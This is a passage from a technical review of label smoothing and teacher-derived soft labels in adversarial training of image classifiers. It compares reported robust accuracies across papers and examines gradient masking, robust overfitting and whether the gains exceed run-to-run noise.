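Pang and colleagues got better evidence from a longer test on ResNet-18, running PGD for 1,000 steps from 10 starting points, once with cross-entropy and once with the margin loss.

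| Smoothing | Cross-entropy | Margin loss | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52.31% | 50.55% | 1.76 |
| 0.1 | 52.85% | 50.59% | 2.26 |
| 0.2 | 52.92% | 50.90% | 2.02 |
| 0.3 | 53.02% | 50.85% | 2.17 |
| 0.4 | 52.96% | 50.44% | 2.52 |

Smoothing raised accuracy by up to 0.71 points under cross-entropy but by only 0.35 under the margin loss, and at a smoothing of 0.4 the smoothed network did slightly worse than the hard-label network. Pang and colleagues write that mild smoothing adds 0.5 to 1 point under the strong attacks they tried. That range is too high for the margin loss. They acknowledge that smoothing can mask gradients and recommend careful evaluation.

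They also ran two attacks that do not use the network's gradients. ResNet-18's accuracy was between 53.34% and 53.71% under RayS, and between 61.53% and 61.93% under SPSA with 10,000 steps. Both attacks were much weaker than AutoAttack at every level of smoothing, so these results provide little evidence about whether smoothing hides adversarial examples.

Pang and colleagues kept the checkpoint with the highest accuracy under 10-step PGD from each training run. If smoothing makes PGD less effective, this rule may favour a checkpoint on which PGD works poorly over one that is more robust, and the AutoAttack figures would then understate the robustness that smoothing can achieve. Choosing the best checkpoint also removes most of the effect of robust overfitting, the fall in robust test accuracy late in adversarial training while robust training accuracy keeps rising. The experiment therefore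 tests whether smoothing raises peak robust accuracy, but not whether it prevents the later fall.

### Larger networks and faster training

Label smoothing helped less when Pang and colleagues combined it with Softplus, a smooth replacement for the usual activation function, ReLU. On WideResNet-34-10 with Softplus, accuracy under AutoAttack was 52.70% with hard labels, 53.01% with smoothing of 0.1 and 52.91% with 0.2. Smoothing of 0.1 alone had added 0.55 points and Softplus alone 0.51, but together they added 0.82, so their effects overlap.

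The gain disappeared on WideResNet-34-20, which is twice as wide. Accuracy was 53.64% with hard labels, 53.66% with smoothing of 0.1 and 53.39% with 0.2. All three networks used Softplus, so this experiment cannot separate the effect of network size from that of the activation function.

Other details of the recipe had effects about as large as the biggest gain from smoothing. For example, the networks' normalisation layers can run in either of two modes while the training attack is computed, and switching modes lowered the accuracy of the WideResNet-34-10 with Softplus and smoothing of 0.1 from 53.01% to 52.21%.

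Pang and colleagues also tested two faster forms of adversarial training, using only a smoothing level of 0.1 for each. Fast adversarial training takes one attack step from a random starting point. "Free" adversarial training repeats each batch several times and uses the same gradient computation to update both the network and the perturbation. Under AutoAttack, smoothing raised accuracy from 44.06% to 44.50% for the fast method and from 45.66% to 45.91% for the free one. The gap between PGD and AutoAttack accuracy barely changed, whereas Naseer and colleagues found severe masking when they combined one-step examples with much heavier smoothing.

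### Smoothing with a million generated images

*Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023) tested label smoothing with far more training data, adding a million images generated by a diffusion model to CIFAR-10. It compared five levels of smoothing on a WideResNet-28-10 trained with TRADES.

| Smoothing | AutoAttack | PGD, 40 steps | Gap | Clean |
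|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62.83% | 64.32% | 1.49 | 90.40% |
| 0.1 | 63.35% | 64.61% | 1.26 | 91.12% |
| 0.2 | 63.27% | 64.38% | 1.11 | 91.23% |
| 0.3 | 63.12% | 64.35% | 1.23 | 91.06% |
| 0.4 | 62.87% | 64.15% | 1.28 | 90.82% |

A smoothing factor of 0.1 worked best, adding 0.52 points of robust accuracy under AutoAttack and 0.72 points of clean accuracy. At 0.4, the robust gain fell to 0.04 points. The gap between PGD and AutoAttack accuracy was slightly smaller with smoothing than without it, so there is no sign of gradient masking here.

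It seems to matter which labels are smoothed. One experiment in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) smoothed only the labels that another classifier had assigned to additional images, and kept hard labels for the original CIFAR-10 images. The smoothing was meant to reduce the damage from wrong labels, but it lowered robust accuracy, and the drop had no clear relation to the amount of smoothing.

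### Are the gains larger than the noise?

One source of noise in these comparisons is the sample of test images, since a different sample would give slightly different accuracies. The standard error of an accuracy p measured on n images is √(p(1 − p)/n). At 50% accuracy and 10,000 images, this is 0.5 points, so a gain of 0.81 points may look unconvincing.

This figure is too pessimistic for comparing two networks on the same images, because images that both networks get right, or both get wrong, do not affect the difference. If the networks disagree on a share d of the images, the standard error of a small difference is about √(d/n), which is 0.32 points for 10% disagreement and 0.45 points for 20%. The WideResNet's gain of 0.81 points is then 2.6 or 1.8 standard errors. We cannot calculate d from the published accuracies.

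The same training recipe also gives a slightly different network each time. In five runs of TRADES on WideResNet-34-10, Pang and colleagues found a standard deviation of 0.10 points under AutoAttack at 8/255 and 0.24 points at the nearly identical budget of 0.031. Wang and colleagues found 0.12 points for their network with smoothing of 0.1. The difference between two single runs should therefore have a standard deviation of roughly 0.14 to 0.34 points.

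Choosing the best of four smoothing levels inflates the measured gain further. If smoothing had no effect, the best of four smoothed networks would still beat the hard-label network by 0.1 to 0.25 points on average, given the same spread between runs. The gains of 0.73 and 0.81 points are well above this, but the gain of 0.31 with Softplus is barely above it.

We can avoid this selection effect by looking only at smoothing of 0.1, which every CIFAR-10 experiment included.

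| Network and training | AutoAttack, hard labels | AutoAttack, smoothing 0.1 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 48.51% | 48.76% | 0.25 |
| WideResNet-34-10 | 52.19% | 52.74% | 0.55 |
| WideResNet-34-10, Softplus | 52.70% | 53.01% | 0.31 |
| WideResNet-34-20, Softplus | 53.64% | 53.66% | 0.02 |
| WideResNet-34-10, fast training | 44.06% | 44.50% | 0.44 |
| WideResNet-34-10, free training | 45.66% | 45.91% | 0.25 |
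| WideResNet-28-10, generated images | 62.83% | 63.35% | 0.52 |

All seven gains are positive, and they average 0.33 points. If smoothing had no effect and each comparison were a coin toss, all seven would be positive with probability 1/128. No single row is conclusive, and the gain of 0.02 points amounts to only two images, but together the rows suggest a small real improvement on CIFAR-10. An attack stronger than AutoAttack could remove some of this gain.

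### What the leading recipes use

Wang and colleagues used label smoothing of 0.1 in all their experiments, including for their best CIFAR-10 network, which reached 70.69% accuracy under AutoAttack. Much later work builds on their recipe.

Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, describe it as the state-of-the-art framework and follow it exactly for their WideResNets, which presumably means smoothing of 0.1. They add a loss term that pulls the classifier's internal features towards those of a diffusion model. Their best CIFAR-10 network, a vision transformer trained with 50 million generated images, reaches 72.03%. They report the transformer's optimiser, batch size, learning rate and weight decay, but no smoothing factor.

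Huang and colleagues vary the strength and design of their new loss term but not the smoothing. Wang and colleagues' experiment is therefore the closest to a controlled test of smoothing in the current recipes, but it used a million images, far fewer than the leading networks are trained on.

The improvements in new work are about as small as the effect of smoothing. The new loss term raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 67.31% to 67.86% on a WideResNet and from 71.31% to 72.03% on the transformer. A comparison between two methods that used different smoothing could easily be off by as much as these gains.

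### ImageNet

In *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) found that label smoothing had no measurable effect on ImageNet. They started from networks pretrained on clean images and adversarially trained them for 50 epochs. They used a perturbation budget of 4/255 and ran AutoAttack on 5,000 images.

| Smoothing | Vision transformer | ConvNeXt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44.0% | 47.4% |
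| 0.1 | 44.0% | 47.5% |
| 0.2 | 44.2% | 47.3% |

Raising label smoothing from 0.1 to 0.2 increased the transformer's accuracy by 0.2 points and lowered that of ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, by the same amount. Each change is 10 images, and the standard error of each accuracy is about 0.7 points. Increasing the weight decay tenfold lowered the two accuracies to 37.2% and 27.5%. Singh and colleagues kept smoothing at 0.1, the value used in the ordinary training of ConvNeXt.

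The networks trained with "zero" smoothing also had softened labels, so the result does not show that softened labels are useless on ImageNet. Singh and colleagues used heavy data augmentation, including MixUp and CutMix, which combine two pictures and mix their labels in proportion. The same α is also a weaker constraint when there are more classes. With α = 0.1, the smoothed loss is lowest at a margin of 4.5 for ten classes, but at log 9,001, or about 9.1, for a thousand. Adversarially trained ImageNet networks probably reach a margin that large on few attacked pictures.

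Huang and colleagues report higher accuracies on ImageNet, up to 56.42% for a ConvNeXt. They list the attack, optimiser and loss weights for ImageNet but again give no smoothing factor.

### Adjusting the smoothing to each picture

A fixed α smooths every image's label equally, although some images are much closer to a decision boundary than others. *A3T* (2022) describes a proposal by Cheng and colleagues to set the amount of smoothing by how large a perturbation each training image can tolerate. The proposal aims to avoid training the model to be fully confident on attacked images, because that encourages overfitting.

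This adaptive method would need a more careful evaluation than fixed smoothing, because training estimates each picture's tolerance by attacking the current network. If smoothing makes that attack less effective, the estimate will be too high, and later training steps will use labels based on it. A useful control would be a network trained with a fixed α equal to the average of the adaptive values, to test whether any gain comes from adapting α to each picture or from smoothing in general.

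Early stopping would be a second control. Pang and colleagues' survey of training settings lists Cheng and colleagues' method as trained for 200 epochs without early stopping. Some of the method's benefit could therefore come from reducing robust overfitting, which early stopping also reduces.

### Does calibrated confidence explain the gain?

Pang and colleagues suggest that smoothing helps by calibrating the network's confidence. Adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks classify 80% to 85% of clean test images correctly, but hard labels push their confidence towards 100%. Smoothing lowers the target confidence to a level closer to their accuracy.

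This gives a rough prediction of the best α. With ten classes, the smoothed label assigns the true class a probability of 1 − 0.9α. If the best α makes this probability match the network's accuracy, then α should be about (1 − accuracy)/0.9. Wang and colleagues' network had 90.40% clean accuracy with hard labels, so the predicted α is 0.107, close to the best tested value of 0.1. Clean accuracy is the right figure because TRADES compares the labels only with the network's outputs on clean images.

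In Pang and colleagues' main experiments, however, the labels apply to attacked images. Accuracy under PGD was 53.58% for ResNet-18 and 56.60% for the WideResNet, so the predicted α is about 0.5. The best values were 0.3 and 0.2, and in both networks the gain was already smaller at 0.4. Clean accuracy gives closer predictions, 0.19 and 0.15, but there is no good reason to use it when the network trains only on attacked images.

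The explanation is also incomplete, because a temperature applied after training improves calibration but not robustness. Smoothing must therefore change what the network learns, perhaps by reducing the pressure to increase margins on images it already classifies correctly, which would leave more capacity for difficult ones. Testing this would require measuring calibration and robust accuracy together, and including networks whose confidence was limited in some other way during training.

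Another explanation, from *Label Noise in Adversarial Training* (2021), is that an attack changes an image's true label distribution, so the original hard label becomes partly wrong. The network eventually memorises these errors, which leads to robust overfitting. *Soften to Defend* (2024) also links robust overfitting to noisy hard labels.

Wang and colleagues' results suggest that uniform smoothing does something other than prevent overfitting, at least at a strength of 0.1. Without generated images, their network's accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 54.37% at its best checkpoint to 45.29% at the end of training, even though smoothing of 0.1 was apparently in place. With a million generated images the fall disappeared, yet smoothing still added half a point.

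There is still no agreed explanation of how softer labels both raise peak robustness and reduce overfitting, as *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) notes. One clear limitation of uniform smoothing is that it gives every wrong class the same probability, so a cat image that an attack has pushed towards "dog" gets the same label as one pushed towards "truck". A trained network can give these two images different labels.

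## Soft labels taken from a trained model during adversarial training

Soft labels that differ from image to image usually come from knowledge distillation, in which a student network learns to match the outputs of a teacher network. Defensive distillation did this with clean images and failed against better attacks. Later methods combine distillation with adversarial training, changing only the labels and still training the student on newly generated adversarial images.

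### From the teacher's outputs to a training label

*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* gives the distillation loss for an attacked picture x + δ, which in a common notation is

L = (1 − λ) · CE(student, y) + λ · KL(t ‖ s)

The first term is cross-entropy with the hard label y. In the second term, t and s are the teacher's and student's probabilities after dividing the logits by a temperature T. KL is Σ tₖ log(tₖ/sₖ), which is zero when t and s match. The weight λ sets how closely the student follows the teacher.

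At T = 1, this loss equals cross-entropy with the blended label (1 − λ)y + λt, apart from a term that does not depend on the student. If the teacher gave every class the probability 1/K, the blend would be uniform smoothing with α = λ.

Suppose the teacher gives the cat picture logits of 4 for cat, 2 for dog and 1 for truck. A temperature of 2 turns these into probabilities of 0.629, 0.231 and 0.140. With λ = 0.7, the blended label is 0.740 for cat, 0.162 for dog and 0.098 for truck. Uniform smoothing with the same weight on cat would give dog and truck 0.130 each. The blended label sets a target margin of 1.52 over dog and 2.02 over truck, while the uniform label sets 1.74 for both.

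One training step with this label works as follows:

1. Attack the student with PGD, typically for 10 steps. Suppose the attacked picture gets probabilities of 0.348, 0.574 and 0.078, so the student answers "dog".
2. Run the teacher and blend its probabilities with the hard label, which gives 0.740, 0.162 and 0.098.
3. Subtract the label from the student's probabilities to get the loss gradient at each logit: −0.392 for cat, 0.412 for dog and −0.020 for truck.
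4. Update the student against this gradient. The cat logit rises, the dog logit falls and the truck logit barely moves. A hard label would have pushed truck down as well, with a gradient of 0.078.

Published methods differ in whether the teacher receives the clean or the attacked picture. In the loss above, it receives the attacked one. *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes several alternatives. Robust soft-label distillation, which Zi and colleagues proposed in 2021, uses the teacher's outputs on the clean picture as the label for both the clean and the attacked version. AdaAD uses the teacher's outputs on the attacked picture, including during the search for the attack. A teacher can adjust the label to the direction of the attack only if it receives the attacked picture.

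These methods need a robust teacher before training starts, but others take the labels from the network being trained. *Self-Adaptive Training* (2020) builds soft labels from the network's predictions. Temporal ensembling, which Yinpeng Dong and colleagues applied to adversarial training, keeps a running average of the network's past predictions for each training image and uses it as a soft target.

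Wu, Wang and Chen (2023), in *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training*, average the parameters instead. Their teacher is a running average of the student's parameters, with 99.5% of the old average kept at each update. It labels the clean picture, and its label is

λᵢ · teacher's probabilities + (1 − λᵢ) · hard label

where λᵢ equals λ minus the gap between the teacher's top probability and its probability for the true class, with a minimum of zero. If the teacher gives cat 0.3, dog 0.5 and truck 0.2, the gap is 0.2 and λ = 0.7 drops to 0.5. The label is then 0.65, 0.25 and 0.10. This rule always keeps the true class ahead by at least 1 − λ. On CIFAR-10, λ rises from 0.7 to 0.95 during training and the temperature falls from 2.5 to 2, so the student relies more on the teacher as the teacher improves.

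Wu and colleagues gave each picture a single label because they had found that a robust network's outputs change little under attack, even when the attack succeeds.

### A higher peak or a smaller decline

Robust overfitting makes it harder to compare soft labels with hard labels, because a soft label can raise peak robust accuracy or only reduce the later fall, which early stopping also does. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020) tested regularisation and data augmentation as remedies for the fall. At convergence, none did better than early stopping, although one semi-supervised method did at some epochs. A fair comparison therefore uses the best checkpoint of a hard-label network as the baseline for a soft label.

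Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Overfitting may be mitigated by properly learned smoothening*, combined distillation with stochastic weight averaging, which averages the parameters from many points in training. They used two teachers, one adversarially trained and one ordinarily trained. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* reports that soft-label methods of this kind raised CIFAR-10 accuracy from 41% to 48%. That probably compares networks at the end of training, because the paper's own hard-label network reached 47.8% at its best checkpoint and 42.5% at its last. If so, early stopping would have achieved about the same accuracy.

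Wu and colleagues report both checkpoints under AutoAttack, for an 18-layer network with a budget of 8/255.

| Dataset and training | Best, hard labels | Best, soft labels | Last, hard labels | Last, soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PGD | 48.81% | 50.38% | 43.19% | 47.18% |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 50.10% | 51.02% | 48.17% | 50.40% |
| CIFAR-100, PGD | 24.95% | 26.87% | 19.66% | 24.23% |
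| CIFAR-100, TRADES | 24.71% | 26.42% | 23.78% | 25.15% |
| Tiny ImageNet, PGD | 18.06% | 19.46% | 15.86% | 18.83% |
| Tiny ImageNet, TRADES | 17.35% | 19.17% | 16.40% | 18.86% |

Soft labels raised the peak by 0.9 to 1.9 points in all six rows. Uniform smoothing added at most 0.73 points to the same type of network on CIFAR-10 in Pang and colleagues' tests. With PGD training on CIFAR-10, soft labels gained 3.99 points at the last checkpoint, of which 1.57 came from a higher peak and 2.42 from a smaller decline. The soft-label network still declined to 47.18%, below the 48.81% that hard labels gave with early stopping.

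*Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* compares several methods on CIFAR-10 using one larger network, WideResNet-28-10. The stronger attack, A³, automatically adjusts its random starting points and drops some images based on attack statistics.

| Training | Clean | PGD | A³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard labels | 87.19% | 56.44% | 51.80% |
| Self-adaptive training | 86.94% | 57.52% | 52.94% |
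| Temporal ensembling | 85.83% | 58.31% | 52.84% |
| Distillation with weight averaging | 88.28% | 57.93% | 53.49% |
| Difficulty-proportional smoothing | 86.17% | 58.14% | 53.98% |
| Difficulty-proportional smoothing with weight averaging | 87.14% | 60.07% | 55.91% |

All the methods gained at least one point under A³, apparently at their best checkpoints. Temporal ensembling gained 1.87 points under PGD but only 1.04 under A³. The comparison is not fully controlled, because the hard-label result is identical to that of a 110-epoch run, while the other networks trained for 200 epochs.

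### Soft labels without weight averaging

Distillation with weight averaging changes both the labels and the parameters, so its gain does not isolate the effect of the labels. Wu and colleagues measured each change separately. The table lists the gains over plain adversarial training, in points under AutoAttack.

| Dataset and network | Averaging alone | Soft labels alone | Both | Added by labels to averaging |
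|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 1.12 | 1.57 | 2.04 | 0.92 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-34-10 | 1.85 | 1.13 | 1.98 | 0.13 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 1.32 | 1.92 | 2.56 | 1.24 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-34-10 | 1.77 | 0.90 | 2.01 | 0.24 |
| Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 1.24 | 1.40 | 2.17 | 0.93 |
| Tiny ImageNet, WideResNet-34-10 | 2.01 | 1.09 | 2.25 | 0.24 |

On the small network, soft labels helped more than averaging and added about a point when combined with it. On the large network they added 0.13 to 0.24 points, which is within the usual variation between training runs. Wu and colleagues did not retune λ and the temperature for the large network, so better settings might help. The teacher is the averaged network, so some of the gain from soft labels alone may come from averaging, passed to the student through the labels.

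The same caution applies to the headline result on CIFAR-100. Wu and colleagues report 28.50% robust accuracy for ResNet-18, against 26.30% for Dong and colleagues' temporal ensembling. Wu and colleagues' network also used weight averaging and adversarial weight perturbation, which trains a network to withstand small changes to its parameters. With soft labels alone, their ResNet-18 reached 26.87%.

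Weight averaging does not reliably prevent overfitting. *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* (2021) found that the averaged network also lost robust accuracy after the learning rate dropped. Chen and colleagues considered both averaging and the ordinarily trained teacher essential for preventing this decline, but *Label Noise in Adversarial Training* reports that distillation from an adversarially trained teacher can prevent it without either, if the parameters are well chosen. Chen and colleagues' full combination no longer prevented overfitting consistently when the starting epoch and decay rate of the averaging changed. The evidence that soft labels reduce the decline is therefore stronger than the evidence that averaging does, but on large networks averaging accounts for most of the increase in peak robust accuracy.

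### Wrong labels or memorised ones

According to the label-noise explanation, the attack makes the hard label partly wrong, and a teacher's label should be closer to the truth. Wu and colleagues' teacher sees only the clean picture, yet its labels raised peak robust accuracy by one to two points. The gain therefore does not depend on adjusting the label to each attack, though the hard label might be too confident for every version of the picture.

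*Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima* (2021) found that deliberately adding label noise at rates above 0.3 was very effective at preventing robust overfitting, which is harder to reconcile with this explanation. If wrong labels caused overfitting, more of them should have made it worse. One possible explanation is that noise redrawn at every step gives the network no fixed wrong label to learn, and on average equals uniform smoothing with α equal to the noise rate. The overfitting would then come from fitting a fixed, fully confident label exactly, which is closer to the memorisation explanation.

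*Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* makes the most detailed case for memorisation. It ranks the CIFAR-10 training pictures by how often a network misclassified them during training. Robust test accuracy started to fall after the learning rate dropped, just as the network began to fit attacked versions of the 10,000 hardest pictures. Networks reached up to 100% robust accuracy on the hardest 5,000 pictures when trained on them and 0% when trained without them. Part of this contrast is circular, since the ranking picks pictures that networks tend to get wrong.

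Another experiment, which does not have this problem, compared training on only the 10,000 hardest pictures with training on only the 10,000 easiest. Ordinary training gave nearly the same clean test accuracy in both cases, 77.60% with the hardest pictures and 78.46% with the easiest. Adversarial training gave 39.56% robust test accuracy with the easiest pictures but 8.68% with the hardest, which is below the 10% of random guessing. The hard pictures therefore contain enough information for ordinary classification but almost none that a network can use for robust classification.

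Randomly relabeling the 5,000 hardest images lowered final accuracy under A³ only from 46.07% to 45.67%, so their correct hard labels helped robustness little more than random labels did. Removing those images raised accuracy to 48.81%.

Difficulty-proportional smoothing, the method that came out of these experiments, keeps hard images but smooths each label according to how often the network misclassified the clean image up to epoch 90. On CIFAR-10, the easiest image keeps a hard label, and the hardest gets 0.5 for the true class, with the rest spread evenly. The average true-class probability is 0.897, about the same as with uniform smoothing of α = 0.11. In a 110-epoch comparison, accuracy under A³ was 51.80% with hard labels, 51.99% with uniform smoothing of about the same average softness, and 54.03% with difficulty-proportional smoothing.

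The theoretical argument for proportional smoothing is weaker than this experiment. The proof minimises a linear function of the smoothing factors between fixed limits, and such a function reaches its minimum at the limits. The proof would therefore favour full smoothing for hard images and none for easy ones, with no intermediate amounts.

### Features that classes share

*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* proposes a third explanation, based on features that similar classes share. A wheel feature, for example, raises the logits of both cars and trucks. A network trained to give trucks zero probability on images of cars therefore learns to ignore the feature, even though it helps to rule out cats and frogs. Soft labels leave some probability for the similar class, so the loss penalizes the shared feature less.

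To measure this, the study computes how much each internal feature contributes to each class's logit on attacked images, then sums the positive similarities between classes. On CIFAR-10, the sum over 90 ordered pairs of classes was 25.6 at the best checkpoint and 9.0 at the last, or about 0.28 and 0.10 per pair. With distillation, the two checkpoints showed no large difference. However, the measure does not track robustness throughout training. It was 16.7 at epoch 10, when robust accuracy was 36.9%, and 9.0 at the last epoch, when robust accuracy was 42.5%.

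A toy model shows how training could discard a useful feature. Each of three classes has one feature of its own, and each pair of classes shares one. Features have mean μ and standard deviation σ where present, and the attacker can move each by ε. A linear classifier puts weight w₁ on the classes' own features and w₂ on the shared ones. For a picture of class 1, the margin over a rival under attack is

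w₁(a − 2ε) + w₂(b − 2ε)

where a is class 1's own feature and b is the feature that class 1 shares with the other rival. The attacker chooses the rival with the smaller b, and the smaller of two such values averages μ − σ/√π. Shared features therefore increase the average margin only if ε is below (μ − σ/√π)/2, whereas a class's own feature does so up to μ/2. Between these limits, training sets w₂ to zero, although a positive w₂ would make a correct answer more likely.

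Label smoothing raises the lower limit in this model, which the study presents as support for distillation. But the smoothing term rewards higher logits for the rival classes, and only the shared features can raise them, so the result is nearly built into the model. The term also smooths uniformly, so if the model captured the main effect, uniform smoothing should help about as much as a teacher's labels. In real networks it usually helps less.

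Difficulty-proportional smoothing challenges this explanation more directly. Its labels give all wrong classes equal probability, yet it did better under A³ than the three methods that use a network's predictions. How much each picture's label is softened may matter more than which wrong classes receive the probability. Wu and colleagues' settings search suggests that the choice of classes still has some value, since moderate temperatures worked better than the uniform limit. A control that keeps the teacher's probability for the true class and spreads the rest evenly would separate the two effects.

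### Hard pictures and hard classes

Some classes are much harder to defend than others, and Zhao and colleagues argue that the harder ones should get sharper labels. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with labels that put 0.80 on the true class for every picture, then raised this to 0.95 for hard classes and lowered it to 0.65 for easy ones. Robust accuracy on the two hardest classes rose from 24.2% to 30.2% and from 30.9% to 39.1%, while average robust accuracy rose from 52.12% to 52.36%. Their full method applies the same idea to distillation by lowering the teacher's temperature for classes on which the student makes larger errors.

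Giving the easy classes softer labels looks like the opposite of difficulty-proportional smoothing, which softens hard pictures the most, because CIFAR-10's hard pictures are concentrated in the hard classes. Yet difficulty-proportional smoothing raised accuracy under A³ from 35.98% to 39.44% on the five hardest classes and from 67.62% to 68.66% on the five easiest. Both results can hold, because softer labels for the easy classes may shift decision boundaries in favour of the hard ones, while softer labels for individual outliers stop the network from memorising them. However, Zhao and colleagues measured this first experiment only with PGD, which unequal smoothing could make weaker on some classes than on others. Accuracy per class under AutoAttack would show whether it did.

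### Are these gains also masking?

Chen and colleagues tested for gradient masking with transferred attacks, and their published code evaluates networks with 20 steps of PGD. Neither is strong evidence against masking, since weak transfer is compatible with it. The later A³ result for distillation with weight averaging is stronger evidence. Wu and colleagues used AutoAttack throughout and ran general checks for masking. For difficulty-proportional smoothing, robust accuracy under the margin decomposition ensemble was 54.07%, compared with 51.93% for hard labels, almost the same as under A³.

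These are all standard attacks. A³ is called "adaptive" because it adjusts its own search, not because it was designed to target soft labels.

Soft labels from a teacher should cause less masking than uniform smoothing, because they give rival classes different probabilities. The rival logits are then less likely to tie, and a cross-entropy attack can push towards the most likely rival. Multi-step training attacks discourage plateaus with both kinds of label. In the comparison on WideResNet-28-10, the gap between accuracy under PGD and under A³ was 4.64 points with hard labels. Among the four soft-label methods without further additions, it was between 4.16 and 4.58 points for three and 5.47 for temporal ensembling.

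With PGD training on SVHN, most of the gain from difficulty-proportional smoothing disappeared under a stronger attack. Compared with hard labels, it raised accuracy under PGD from 52.88% to 76.53% (23.65 points), but accuracy under A³ only from 35.20% to 42.01% (6.81 points). Plain smoothing had a similar problem, but the effect did not appear with TRADES. The study likens the pattern to gradient masking.

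Using soft labels in the training attack also risks producing training pictures that are not adversarial. Suppose the student gives a clean cat picture probabilities of 0.844 for cat and 0.114 and 0.042 for the two rival classes, and the soft label is 0.740, 0.162 and 0.098. The loss gradient is then +0.104 for cat and negative for both rivals, so an attack that raises this loss makes the student more confident in the right answer. *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima* avoids this by smoothing labels only in the parameter update, and the SVHN experiments did the same to reduce masking. Wu and colleagues use the soft label in both the attack and the update. Their AutoAttack gains show that this did not ruin the training, but comparing it with a version that uses hard labels in the attack would show whether it reduced robustness.

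An attack designed for these defences could also use the teacher. In Wu and colleagues' method, the teacher is a running average of the defended network (the student), so an attacker with the student's training record could rebuild the teacher and follow its gradients wherever the student's are uninformative. Naseer and colleagues' guided attack uses an ordinary network in a similar way.
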